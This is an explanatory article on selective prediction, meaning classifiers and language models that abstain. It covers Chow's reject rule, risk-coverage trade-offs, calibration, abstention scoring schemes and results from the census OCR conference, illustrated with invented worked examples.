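# Selective prediction, from Chow's reject rule to assistants that say "I don't know"

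## What it means for a predictor to abstain

Selective prediction is a machine learning technique that lets a predictor decline to answer. A program that reads postcodes, labels photographs or answers questions normally returns something for every input, even when it has very little to go on. A selective predictor answers some inputs and leaves the others to a person or a slower system. The hope is that it withholds most of the answers it would have got wrong. The idea is nearly as old as pattern recognition by machine. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory, where one possible decision was to reject the character. Older papers therefore call this a "reject option", while newer ones call it abstaining. A chat assistant does the same thing when it replies "I don't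 know".

### Classifier, confidence score and threshold

The simplest predictor is a classifier, a function that takes an input such as an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, make the classifier *f* selective by pairing it with a second function *g*. The system returns the label from *f* if *g* outputs 1 and "don't know" if *g* outputs 0.

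In practice, *g* usually compares a confidence score with a chosen threshold. The score is a number that is higher when the prediction is thought more likely to be right. The system answers if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. Many neural classifiers already produce a score, because their last layer (a softmax) turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1, one per label. The classifier returns the label with the largest number, and that number serves as the confidence score. A language model writes free text and has no short list of labels, so getting a score from it takes more work, but the threshold works the same way.

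The right threshold depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention. Chow's rule gives the best threshold when someone can put numbers on both, but often nobody can. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where the harm of an unnecessary handover is hard to quantify. They start instead from an error rate that the user is willing to tolerate.

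### Ten questions

Suppose a system names capital cities. The answers and scores below are invented, and the rows are sorted from most to least confident.

| Country | Answer | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 0.96 | right |
| Japan | Tokyo | 0.92 | right |
| Egypt | Cairo | 0.88 | right |
| Australia | Sydney | 0.81 | wrong |
| Canada | Ottawa | 0.74 | right |
| Peru | Lima | 0.63 | right |
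| Turkey | Istanbul | 0.42 | wrong |
| Mongolia | Ulaanbaatar | 0.31 | right |
| Kazakhstan | Almaty | 0.20 | wrong |
| Myanmar | Yangon | 0.13 | wrong |

Three quantities describe what a threshold does to this list. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers. Risk is the share of its answers that are wrong. The joint error rate is the share of all questions, answered or not, that receive a wrong answer, so it equals coverage multiplied by risk. With no threshold, coverage is 100%, and risk and the joint error rate are both 40%.

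| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% | 10% |

Raising the threshold can never increase the joint error rate, because withholding an answer never creates an error. A higher threshold can raise or lower the risk, however. Moving from 0.60 to 0.80 withholds Ottawa and Lima, both correct, so the risk rises from one error in six answers to one in four. A threshold of 0.85 would also withhold Sydney, the one error, leaving three answers and a risk of zero. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, the standard picture of how a selective predictor behaves.

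Papers use different names for the same error rates, which causes confusion. Chow's "error rate" is the joint error rate, the share of all cases that the system accepts and gets wrong. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call this "generalized risk" and use "selective risk" for the share of errors among accepted predictions. In their medical setting, a patient whose scan the system has accepted needs to know the selective risk, which is the chance that the diagnosis is wrong. The joint error rate applies before the scan is submitted, when the system might still decline to diagnose, and is the chance that the patient will get a wrong diagnosis that nobody catches.

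Neither number is enough without coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, point out that a system can lower its joint error rate by withholding answers at random. If the capitals system randomly withheld five of its ten answers, on average two of the remaining five would be wrong, so the joint error rate would drop from 40% to 20%. The risk would stay at 40%, because a wrong answer would be no more likely to be withheld than a right one.

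The same arithmetic applies to published results for assistants. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer model therefore had a coverage of 48% and a joint error rate of 26%, about a third of the older model's 75%. But its risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was 26 divided by 48, or 54%, about twice its joint error rate. The risk for o4-mini was 76%.

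These figures also don't show how well the newer model chose which questions to answer. The two models' risks would be comparable only if a threshold on o4-mini's answers lowered its coverage to 48% too. Zhang and colleagues call this comparing at matched coverage.

### Three reasons for not answering

A low chance of being right is only one reason to abstain. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, groups the reasons by whether they concern the model's knowledge, the question, or human values.

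One example of missing knowledge is a question about the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief. He was a German film and theatre director who may appear in only a few of the texts a model was trained on. Although a reference book would supply the answer, the model should abstain because it would probably get the answer wrong.

Other questions cannot be answered by anyone. Nobody can know what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050, and "What causes the symptoms?" doesn't specify which symptoms. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, count a question as unanswerable when no system or person could infer an answer from the material supplied. Better training should let a model correctly answer many questions about obscure film directors that it now abstains on, but the model should still abstain on the question about 2050.

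A model's confidence is no guide to whether it should answer a harmful request. A model asked to help exploit someone may well have an accurate answer, which would, if anything, do more damage than a garbled one.

Selective prediction in the strict sense deals with the first ground, that the answer would probably be wrong. Experiments on language models do not always separate this from the second. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions they should decline, and its grading instructions put unknown answers and answers outside the model's knowledge under a single heading. This is partly justified, because both cases produce the same "I don't know", and a perfect confidence score would be low in both, since any definite answer to an unanswerable question is unfounded. But Wen and colleagues warn that answerability is hard to capture through a model's confidence. A model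 might learn to spot badly formed questions and still give an unfounded answer about Schlingensief, so a good result on unanswerable questions is weak evidence that it can detect its own likely errors.

The line between answering and abstaining is somewhat unclear when the output is free text. Wen and colleagues count a reply such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. To compute coverage and risk, however, a grader must count each reply as either an answer or an abstention, so a strict grader and a lenient one can report different coverage for the same replies.

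### Ranking and calibration

The system used the scores in the capitals table only to compare them with a threshold, so their order mattered but their exact values did not. If we square every score, Paris goes from 0.96 to 0.92, Sydney from 0.81 to 0.66, and Yangon from 0.13 to 0.02, but the order stays the same. A threshold of 0.36 now admits the same six answers, including the same single error, that 0.60 admitted before. Every point on the risk-coverage curve stays where it was, but corresponds to a new threshold. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) state in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* that a strictly increasing change of scale leaves the curve unchanged, along with every other measure that depends only on ranking.

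Squaring the scores ruins calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines perfect calibration as a match at every score, so that exactly 80% of all predictions scored 0.8 are correct, for example. Ten questions are far too few to test that, but the averages give a rough check. The original scores average 0.60, and six of the ten answers are right. The squared scores average only 0.45 for the same answers, so they understate the system's reliability.

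This matters to anyone who fixes a threshold in advance by reading the scores as probabilities. Suppose the rule is to answer only at 0.8 or above. If the scores are calibrated, each answer that passes has at least an 80% chance of being right, and the long-run risk cannot exceed 20%. (One error among the four capitals that pass does not contradict this, because four answers are too few to show the long-run risk.) If the scores are squared, only Paris and Tokyo pass the same rule, and coverage falls from 40% to 20%. Inflating the scores is more dangerous. Taking square roots would raise a score of 0.64 to 0.80, so answers with a 64% chance of being right would pass a threshold meant to ensure at least 80%.

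The difficulty goes away with a set of labelled test questions, because one can read the right threshold off the curve whatever scale the scores use. Geifman and El-Yaniv rely on this when they defend the softmax score against critics who objected that softmax outputs are not true probabilities. They reply that selective prediction needs only a coherent ranking from those outputs.

A score can also be calibrated without ranking correct answers above wrong ones, and such a score is no use for deciding when to abstain. In an example from Dey and colleagues, every answer has a confidence of 0.8, 80% of the answers are correct, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The score is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold accepts either all the answers or none of them, so it can't separate the wrong conversions from the correct ones. If the system had started with a score of 0.9 for every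 answer, correcting it to 0.8 would have reduced the average squared gap between score and outcome from 0.17 to 0.16 without helping to identify any wrong answers.

Adjusting scores after training is a weak way to improve abstention. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling, the most common such adjustment, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. It can reorder inputs slightly, because the softmax score depends on all the labels at once. In their tests with three sizes of network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it consistently improved calibration but left the shortfall from a perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the predictions, reduced the shortfall most. Some adjustments, such as histogram binning, make abstention worse because they give a whole range of scores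 the same value, so the choice among the tied answers is effectively random.

Miscalibration also harms the ranking of answers when it is uneven. Squaring changes every score by the same rule, so the order stays the same. But if a system is overconfident on one kind of question and well calibrated on the rest, wrong answers to the first kind move above right answers to the others. Kamath and colleagues examine calibration for this reason, although the measures they report depend only on order.

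### From 1957 to the present

Chow published his first paper on the subject in 1957 and his second in 1970. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, by Hellman and Raviv, also appeared in 1970. El-Yaniv and Wiener followed in 2010, Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017 with work on deep networks, and Kamath and colleagues in 2020 with work on question answering. Papers on language models include Kadavath and colleagues (2022), R-Tuning and Idk-SFT (both 2024), OpenAI (2025), and TruthRL and Zhang and colleagues (both 2026).

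## Chow's rule for when to reject

### Reading characters on bank documents

In 1957 Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation. His paper, reprinted with its 1970 sequel in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), dealt with numerals and a few symbols printed in magnetic ink on cheques and similar documents. The reading machine magnetised each character, passed it under a read head that turned its shape into an electrical signal, and sampled the signal as a list of voltages. With perfect printing and noiseless electronics, every 4 would produce the same list and the machine would never misread one. But print deteriorates and circuits add noise, so the machine had to decide which character had produced a list that didn't exactly match the ideal list for any of them.

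One simple design scores the signal against the ideal signal for each character and picks the character with the highest score. It rejects when the second-highest score is too close to the highest, for example above a fixed fraction of it. Chow described this scheme and showed that it was not optimal for either of the two kinds of noise he analyzed. The fixed fraction does not depend on how the noise behaves or how serious a misreading would be.

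Chow's own approach assigned a loss to every combination of true character and decision, with rejection as one of the decisions. He required only that, for each character, the loss be larger for a misreading than for a rejection, and larger for a rejection than for a correct reading. Different errors could have different losses. Chow remarked that reading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a 9. For each list of voltages, the optimal machine computes the expected loss of every decision and chooses the decision with the smallest.

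To compute those expected losses, the machine needs the frequency of each character and the probability that each one produces a given list of voltages. Together these give the posterior probability of each character, which is its true probability given the signal.

Chow also considered users who don't want to assign losses to outcomes. They fix the share of characters that the machine may reject, and want as few errors as possible within that limit. He proved that the best machine for them accepts a character when its posterior probability reaches a constant set by the permitted reject rate, and rejects it otherwise. The machine that minimises expected loss has the same form when the loss is the same for every misreading, the same for every rejection and the same for every correct reading.

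### Deriving the threshold

With those uniform costs the derivation takes a few lines. Let an error cost 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection *d*. Suppose the most probable class has posterior probability *m*. Answering with that class is wrong with probability 1 − *m*, so its expected cost is 1 − *m*. Any other class is less likely to be right and costs more on average, so the only real choice is between the top class and rejection. Answering is at least as cheap when 1 − *m* ≤ *d*, which gives Chow's rule:

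**Answer with the most probable class if its posterior probability is at least 1 − *d*. Otherwise reject.**

Real costs rarely come on a scale from 0 to 1, but Chow's formula converts them by setting *d* equal to (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer). If a clerk's check costs 50 cents, a misread cheque costs $20 and a correct reading costs nothing, *d* is 0.025, and the machine should answer only when it is at least 97.5% likely to be right.

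If the penalty for rejection, *d*, is high enough, rejecting is never better than answering. With *k* classes, the posterior probabilities sum to 1, so the largest is at least 1/*k*. If an error has a penalty of 1, choosing the most probable class has an expected penalty of at most 1 − 1/*k*, and rejecting can't improve on that once *d* reaches this limit. The limit is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for the ten digits. A machine reading digits may therefore be right to answer when its best guess has only a 15% chance of being correct, if the penalty for rejection is nearly as large as the penalty for an error.

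At the other extreme, *d* = 0, the rule accepts only inputs whose class is certain. Chow described such an error-free machine in 1957. It rejects every signal that more than one character could have produced, so it is useful only if the noise is bounded. Under Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, any character can produce any voltages, even if the probability is tiny, so the machine would reject everything.

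### What each rejection buys

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out how the joint error rate falls as the reject rate rises. Engineers had already been plotting this tradeoff from test data, but there was little theory about the shape of the curve.

Lowering *d* by a tiny amount raises the threshold 1 − *d* slightly, so the system rejects a thin slice of inputs that it previously accepted. These inputs were at or just above the old threshold, so each had a probability of almost exactly *d* of being answered wrongly. If the slice makes up a share Δ*R* of all inputs, rejecting it removes *d* × Δ*R* from the joint error rate. The slope of a graph of joint error rate against reject rate is therefore −*d*.

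Adding up the slices gives the joint error rate itself. Write *R*(*t*) for the reject rate when the reject cost is *t*, and *E*(*d*) for the joint error rate when it is *d*. Starting from *t* = 0, where there are no errors, and raising *t* to *d*, the sum is

*E*(*d*) = −∫ *t* d*R*(*t*), taken from *t* = 0 to *t* = *d*.

The formula has a minus sign because the reject rate falls as the penalty for rejecting rises. It holds for any input distribution, as long as the system follows the optimal rule.

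Because the slope is −*d*, the first rejections reduce errors the most. The system rejects the most ambiguous inputs first, and with two classes it would have got up to half of them wrong. Later it rejects inputs that it would mostly have got right. *Cost of postselection in decision theory (2015)*, which applies Chow's relation to telling two quantum states apart, describes this pattern as diminishing returns.

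Suppose that in a two-class problem the top posterior probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the system rejects everything below 1 − *d*. The rejected range has length 0.5 − *d* out of a total of 0.5, so the reject rate is 1 − 2*d* and coverage is 2*d*. The error probabilities of the accepted inputs are spread evenly between 0 and *d*, so the risk is their average, *d*/2, and the joint error rate is 2*d* × *d*/2 = *d*². Chow's integral gives the same result, since *R* falls by 2 for each unit of *t*, and the integral of 2*t* from 0 to *d* is *d*².

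| Reject cost *d* | Reject rate | Joint error rate | Risk | Average cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 16% | 20% | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 9% | 15% | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4% | 10% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1% | 5% | 0.09 |

Rejecting the first 20% of inputs lowers the joint error rate by nine percentage points, and the next three batches of the same size lower it by seven, five and three. At *d* = 0.2 the system rejects 60% of inputs and makes errors on 4% of all inputs, or 10% of those it answers. The average loss is 0.04 for the errors plus 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the rejections, which totals 0.16, compared with 0.25 if the system answered everything.

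The 60% reject rate is high because this example contains so many ambiguous inputs. Chow's own example was closer to a real measurement. Two equally common classes produce readings that follow bell curves with the same spread but different averages. The optimal rule rejects readings within a certain distance of the midpoint between the averages. With *d* = 0.2 again and averages two standard deviations apart, his formulas give a reject rate of 33% and a joint error rate of 4.5%, down from 15.9% with no rejection. If the averages are four standard deviations apart, rejecting 4% of inputs cuts the joint error rate from 2.3% to just under 1%. In both cases, about one in three rejected inputs would have been an error. The proportion can't vary much at this reject cost, because every rejected input has between a 20% and a 50% chance of being answered wrongly. Better separation helps mainly by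 making fewer inputs ambiguous.

Two further results were meant for engineers. The risk can never exceed *d*, just as a threshold of 0.8 on calibrated scores keeps it at or below 20%, and in the evenly spread case it is half of *d*.

The other is a way to estimate the error rate without looking for errors. A machine records each reject as it happens, but a person usually has to inspect the accepted characters to find the errors. Chow's integral contains only the reject rate, so an engineer can run the machine on unlabelled characters at a range of thresholds, count the rejects and compute the error rate. Chow also suggested plotting the curve predicted by a designer's assumptions about the noise alongside the curve found in tests. A mismatch would show that the assumptions needed revising.

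### The same rule as an exam marking scheme

Tests of question answering usually give marks rather than costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, abstaining earns *a* and a wrong answer loses *L*. With a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That beats *a* when

*p* > (*a* + *L*) / (1 + *L*).

This is Chow's rule expressed in marks. Compared with a right answer, a wrong answer loses the candidate 1 + *L* marks and abstaining loses them 1 − *a*, so *d* = (1 − *a*)/(1 + *L*).

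If abstaining and wrong answers both score zero, as in many exams, the threshold is 0 and a candidate should always guess. If abstaining still scores zero but a wrong answer loses 1 mark, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 marks and 90% with a penalty of 9. Multiple-choice exams with five options sometimes deduct a quarter of a mark for each error, which puts the threshold at 20%. This equals the chance that a blind guess is correct, so blind guessing gains nothing on average, but any real knowledge makes answering worthwhile.

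Rewarding abstention affects the decision in the same way as penalizing errors. A scheme that gives half a mark for abstaining and no penalty for errors has a threshold of 50%, and so does one that gives nothing for abstaining and deducts one mark for each error. The formula therefore covers both the rewards that developers use to train language models and the penalties that some benchmarks apply.

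If the ten capital-city questions are scored as an exam, with 1 mark for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, answering all ten earns 6 − 4 = 2 marks. At a 50% threshold, the system answers six questions, five of them correctly, and earns 4. At an 85% threshold, it answers only three, all correctly, and earns 3.

### Fixing a cost, a risk or a coverage

A user may be unable to name a reject cost, for example when an error harms a patient but a rejection takes up a doctor's time. The user might instead set a maximum risk and ask for as many answers as possible, or set a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest risk.

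Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same kind of rule is optimal for all three problems. An optimal system predicts as it would without a reject option, and accepts the prediction if its expected loss is below a threshold. When every error has the same loss, this is equivalent to Chow's rule, which accepts a prediction if its probability of being wrong is low enough.

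To see why, suppose a system accepts some inputs with a 30% chance of error and rejects an equally large group with a 10% chance. Swapping the two groups lowers the risk and leaves coverage unchanged. Any system that accepts riskier inputs than some it rejects can be improved this way, so the best system must accept the safest inputs up to some cut-off.

In the evenly spread example, a reject cost of 0.2, a maximum risk of 10% and a minimum coverage of 40% all lead to a threshold of 0.8. The threshold for a maximum risk of 10% is below 0.9 because risk is an average over all the answers, so very safe answers offset others that are individually riskier than 10%. A threshold of 0.9 would lower the risk to 5%, but it would also lower the coverage to 20%, half of the 40% that the risk target allows.

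The three formulations also behave differently when the inputs change. Suppose the inputs become harder, so that the top posterior probability is now spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.95.

| What the user fixed | New threshold | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject cost of 0.2 | 0.80 | 33% | 12.5% |
| Minimum coverage of 40% | 0.77 | 40% | 14% |
| Maximum risk of 10% | 0.85 | 22% | 10% |

The user who fixed coverage now has to accept answers that the others would reject, and the user who fixed the risk loses nearly half of the original coverage. So it matters which quantity a user fixes, even though the rule has the same form.

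A threshold on the highest posterior probability has to accept or reject tied inputs together. In Chow's second example from 1970, two equally common classes have flat distributions that partly overlap. Outside the overlap the class is certain. Inside it, where 37.5% of inputs fall, the more probable class always has a posterior probability of two thirds. Accepting all of these inputs gives 100% coverage with a risk of 12.5%, while rejecting them all gives 62.5% coverage with no errors. A user who requires at least 80% coverage does best by accepting the tied inputs at random, slightly less than half the time, for a risk of about 7%. Franc and colleagues include this kind of randomization in their general rule. With a fixed reject cost, randomization is never necessary, because answering and rejecting have the same expected cost at the threshold.

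This result holds for any fixed classifier, including a poor one. The best way to add a reject option to an existing system is to reject each input on which that system's probability of error exceeds a threshold. Any score that ranks the inputs in the same order works equally well.

### When the probabilities are estimates

Everything so far assumes that the system knows the true posterior probabilities. Chow admitted in 1957 that realistic noise statistics were hard to obtain, though he thought the effort worthwhile for high-grade character recognition. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown (2018)* calls exact knowledge of the posteriors impossible in practice. A real system estimates the posteriors from a limited set of examples and applies the rule to those estimates.

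Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are wrong. In an invented example, a system labels satellite images as water or forest. Near the threshold, its estimated probability of being right is 0.1 too high when it answers "water" and 0.1 too low when it answers "forest". The reject cost is 0.2, so the system accepts estimates of 0.8 or more. It therefore accepts some "water" answers with a true probability of only 0.7 and rejects some "forest" answers with a true probability of 0.85. Moving the threshold can't fix both problems, because raising it rejects more of the good "forest" answers and lowering it accepts more of the bad "water" answers.

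Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class. In the invented example, 0.9 for water and 0.7 for forest would restore the optimal decisions exactly. They reported that the method had advantages over Chow's rule on real remote-sensing images that combined data from several sensors, and said they had proved elsewhere that it gives a better trade-off. Part of this is unsurprising, since a single threshold is the special case in which all the class thresholds are equal, so the best set of class thresholds can't do worse than the best single one. But someone has to choose the thresholds from labelled examples. A system with a hundred classes needs a hundred thresholds, and rare classes may have too few examples to set one reliably. Class thresholds also can't correct errors that vary within a class, such as overconfidence about water only when it lies in shadow.

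Errors in the estimated probabilities that don't change how the inputs rank can be corrected with a new threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification (2020)* points out that even the ranking matters only in part. With two classes and a reject cost of 0.2, the system only has to know whether the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between, so it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A method can therefore learn these boundaries directly, without estimating the probabilities.

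Another approach for two classes starts from the ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases that a classifier catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, as its cut-off moves. The designer picks the two points on the curve that minimise the total cost, and the system rejects any case whose score falls between the two corresponding cut-offs. With true posteriors, this rule is equivalent to Chow's. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* cites studies in which it did better than Chow's rule on real data. A likely reason is that the designer sets the cut-offs from the classifier's observed errors, while Chow's formula assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct.

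The most serious mistakes are those that can't be detected from the system's own probabilities. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences (2025)* analyses them for a different loss, the logarithmic loss commonly used to train neural networks. Under that loss, it is optimal to reject an input when the divergence between the estimated and true probabilities exceeds a limit that varies from input to input. The limit varies because the expected loss comes partly from real uncertainty about the label, as with a smudged character that could be a 3 or an 8, and partly from error in the estimate. If a model gives a class a probability of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, the input should be rejected at most reasonable rejection costs, but the model's output looks the same as it would for a safe input.

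Chow's method for computing error rates from rejects has the same weakness, because an overconfident system rejects too little and so appears more accurate than it is. In *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, Fukunaga and Kessell (1972) tested the method on normally distributed data, using parameters estimated from samples. The error rates they calculated from the reject rates were lower than the actual ones, and the method's performance depended on the number of samples per dimension.

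## Measuring the trade between errors and answers

One can run the system on labeled inputs and record how its risk changes as it rejects more of them, rather than inferring errors from rejections.

### Digits from the census conference

Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, measured how error rate changes with rejection rate at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They used results from the First Census OCR Systems Conference, a test of more than 40 systems for optical character recognition (OCR). Its digit test had 58,646 images of single hand-printed digits. Most entrants submitted a confidence score with each answer, which is enough to draw a whole curve by rejecting the least confident answer, recalculating the risk, and repeating.

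The systems used different preprocessing and different classification algorithms, and the worst made over five times as many errors as the best when they answered everything. Yet nearly all the curves had the same shape. For reject rates *r* from 0 to 15%, one formula with three adjustable numbers fitted them well:

risk = [(*e*₀ − *e*ₘᵢₙ) exp(−*r*/*r*₀) + *e*ₘᵢₙ] / (1 − *r*).

Here *e*₀ is the risk with no rejection, *e*ₘᵢₙ is a floor on the risk, and *r*₀ sets how quickly further rejections stop helping. For two thirds of the systems, the formula was typically within 2% of the measured risk.

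The numerator is Chow's joint error rate, since 1 − *r* is the coverage. Its downward slope is the chance that the next rejected answer is wrong. For the IBM entry, that chance, calculated from the fitted numbers, is 64% for the first rejections, 24% after 5% of the images have been rejected, and 9% after 10%. Geist and Wilkinson called this kind of rejection "inherently inefficient", because a perfect process would reject only wrong answers until none were left. In 23 of 26 systems, the risk initially fell at 53% to 74% of the perfect rate.

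It was unclear whether the curves' common shape came from the digits themselves. Diminishing returns alone do not indicate a fault, because Chow's optimal rule also produces them by rejecting the most doubtful inputs first. The perfect process is a much stricter standard because it requires knowing which answers are wrong.

One system did not follow the pattern. The OCRSYS entry had the lowest risk of all with no rejection, but its confidence scores were almost useless. The fitted formulas give these risks for it and for the IBM entry:

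| Share of images rejected | OCRSYS | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 15% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

OCRSYS is the better choice if every image needs an answer, but IBM is better if a tenth of the images can go to a clerk. Showing this requires comparing the systems at more than one reject rate.

Geist also classified the first 10,000 images himself, typing a question mark whenever a digit looked ambiguous. He rejected 1.22% of them and misread 0.35% of the rest. At the same reject rate, every machine's risk was more than four times as high. The exact ratio means little because only one person read the images, and he read only part of the test, but Geist and Wilkinson thought a gap this large was unlikely to be due to chance.

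### Rejections that look perfect

If the question marks count as errors, Geist's risk with no rejection was 1.57%, about the same as the best machine's. That figure understates how well he could read, because many of his doubtful images could only have been one of two digits, and guessing between the two would have lowered his risk to as little as 0.96%. Counting the question marks as errors also made his rejections look perfect, because every answer he rejected was already counted as wrong.

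Geist and Wilkinson warned that a system can deliberately make its first rejections remove only errors. It replaces each doubtful answer with a character that is not allowed, such as a letter in a test of digits, and gives it low confidence. This makes the system no better at any reject rate, and worse when it has to answer everything, because some of the doubtful answers would have been right. In one entrant's system, which rejected 3% of the images, 90% of the rejected answers were deliberate errors.

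Suppose the capital-cities system changes every answer with confidence below 0.60 to "Atlantis". This replaces three wrong answers (Istanbul, Almaty and Yangon) and one right one (Ulaanbaatar). At a threshold of 0.60, the system still gives six answers, one of them wrong. All four withheld answers are now errors, up from three, but accuracy with no threshold has dropped from 60% to 50%.

### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

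Geist and Wilkinson could compare one system's curve with another's, but they had no way to work out the best curve a machine could achieve. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied that question mathematically in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They treated each pair of risk and coverage values as a point on a plane and asked which points a learning algorithm can achieve from a limited number of training examples. A point is achievable if, with high probability, the algorithm produces a classifier with at most that risk and at least that coverage.

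Ordinary learning is at one end of the best possible curve of risk against coverage, with full coverage and the lowest risk achievable there. Perfect learning is at the other end, where the system must answer as much as possible with exactly zero risk. A system that rejects everything meets the zero-risk requirement, so the question is whether one can guarantee zero risk while still answering some inputs.

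One approach assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the true rule belongs to a known set of candidate rules. The learner discards every rule that gets a training example wrong, then answers an input only if all the remaining rules agree on it. Suppose a component fails above some unknown temperature, the hottest component that survived testing reached 40 degrees, and the coolest that failed reached 50. Every cut-off between the two fits the data, so the learner predicts survival up to 40 degrees and failure from 50, and abstains in between.

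This strategy never makes an error, because the true rule is always among the remaining hypotheses. It also has the highest coverage of any strategy that guarantees zero risk. If another strategy answers an input on which two remaining hypotheses disagree, its answer may be wrong, because either hypothesis could be the true rule given the training data.

If the number of hypotheses |*F*| is finite, then with *m* training examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

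coverage ≥ 1 − (|*F*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

The proof starts with any group of hypotheses that disagree among themselves on more than a share ε of inputs. The whole group can fit all the training examples only if none of them falls among the disputed inputs. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is below e^(−ε*m*). There are 2^|*F*| possible groups, so the chance that at least one such group fits all the examples is at most 2^|*F*| × e^(−ε*m*). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

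With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the system makes no errors and answers at least 92.8% of inputs. The standard guarantee for a learner that always answers is a risk of at most (ln |*F*| + ln(1/δ))/*m*, or 0.8% here. Zero risk becomes much harder to guarantee as the hypotheses multiply, because the coverage formula depends on the number of hypotheses, while the standard formula depends only on the logarithm of that number. With 1,000 hypotheses, the standard risk limit rises only to 1.0%, but the guaranteed coverage falls to 30%. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that no better formula is possible, apart from constant factors.

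If there are infinitely many hypotheses, it may be impossible to guarantee any coverage. The counterexample uses straight lines that divide a plane into two classes. The inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like a closing bracket followed by an opening one, and the true line runs between them. Any new point on an arc lies slightly beyond the straight segment joining the training points on either side of it, so a line can separate that point from its own class while still classifying every training example correctly. This is true however many training examples there are, so the system must reject practically every new input.

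Guaranteed coverage is higher for less contrived inputs. If the inputs come from a fixed number of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, the guaranteed coverage for straight-line classifiers approaches 100% as the training set grows. The strategy is also practical for these classifiers. The system adds a new input to the training data first with one label, then with the other. If a line can separate the classes in both cases, the training data doesn't determine the label, so the system abstains.

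### Why unanimity is not a confidence threshold

The usual confidence score for a straight-line classifier is the input's distance from the line, so a threshold on that score rejects a band of constant width. The region where the lines that fit the training examples disagree varies in width. It is narrow where there are examples close to the boundary on both sides, because every line has to pass between them, and it widens further away. A band therefore rejects some inputs near the narrow part on which every line agrees, and accepts some inputs far from it on which the lines disagree.

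El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that, in the noise-free setting, the unanimity test can improve any other method of rejection. If a method would reject an input on which all the remaining hypotheses agree, the system should answer anyway, because the answer is certain to be right. They improved the distance rule's risk-coverage curve this way.

This is consistent with Chow's result that a threshold is optimal, because Chow's threshold applies to the true probability of being right, and distance from one line estimates that probability poorly. With a finite set of hypotheses, the share of surviving hypotheses that support an answer would work as a score, with the threshold set at 100%.

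But real data rarely meet the assumptions. A smudged digit may have no certain label, and a single mislabelled example can rule out the best hypothesis, or even all of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener left noisy data as an open problem.

They also explain that the whole curve is useful because it contains the best operating point for every user, whether that user fixes a reject cost, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage.

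### Four ways to summarise a curve

Researchers who compare a dozen methods on several datasets usually want one number for each curve. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for a finite test of *N* answers ranked by confidence, which is the average of the risks for the top one, the top two and so on up to all *N*. For the ten capitals, the risks are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, which average 0.189.

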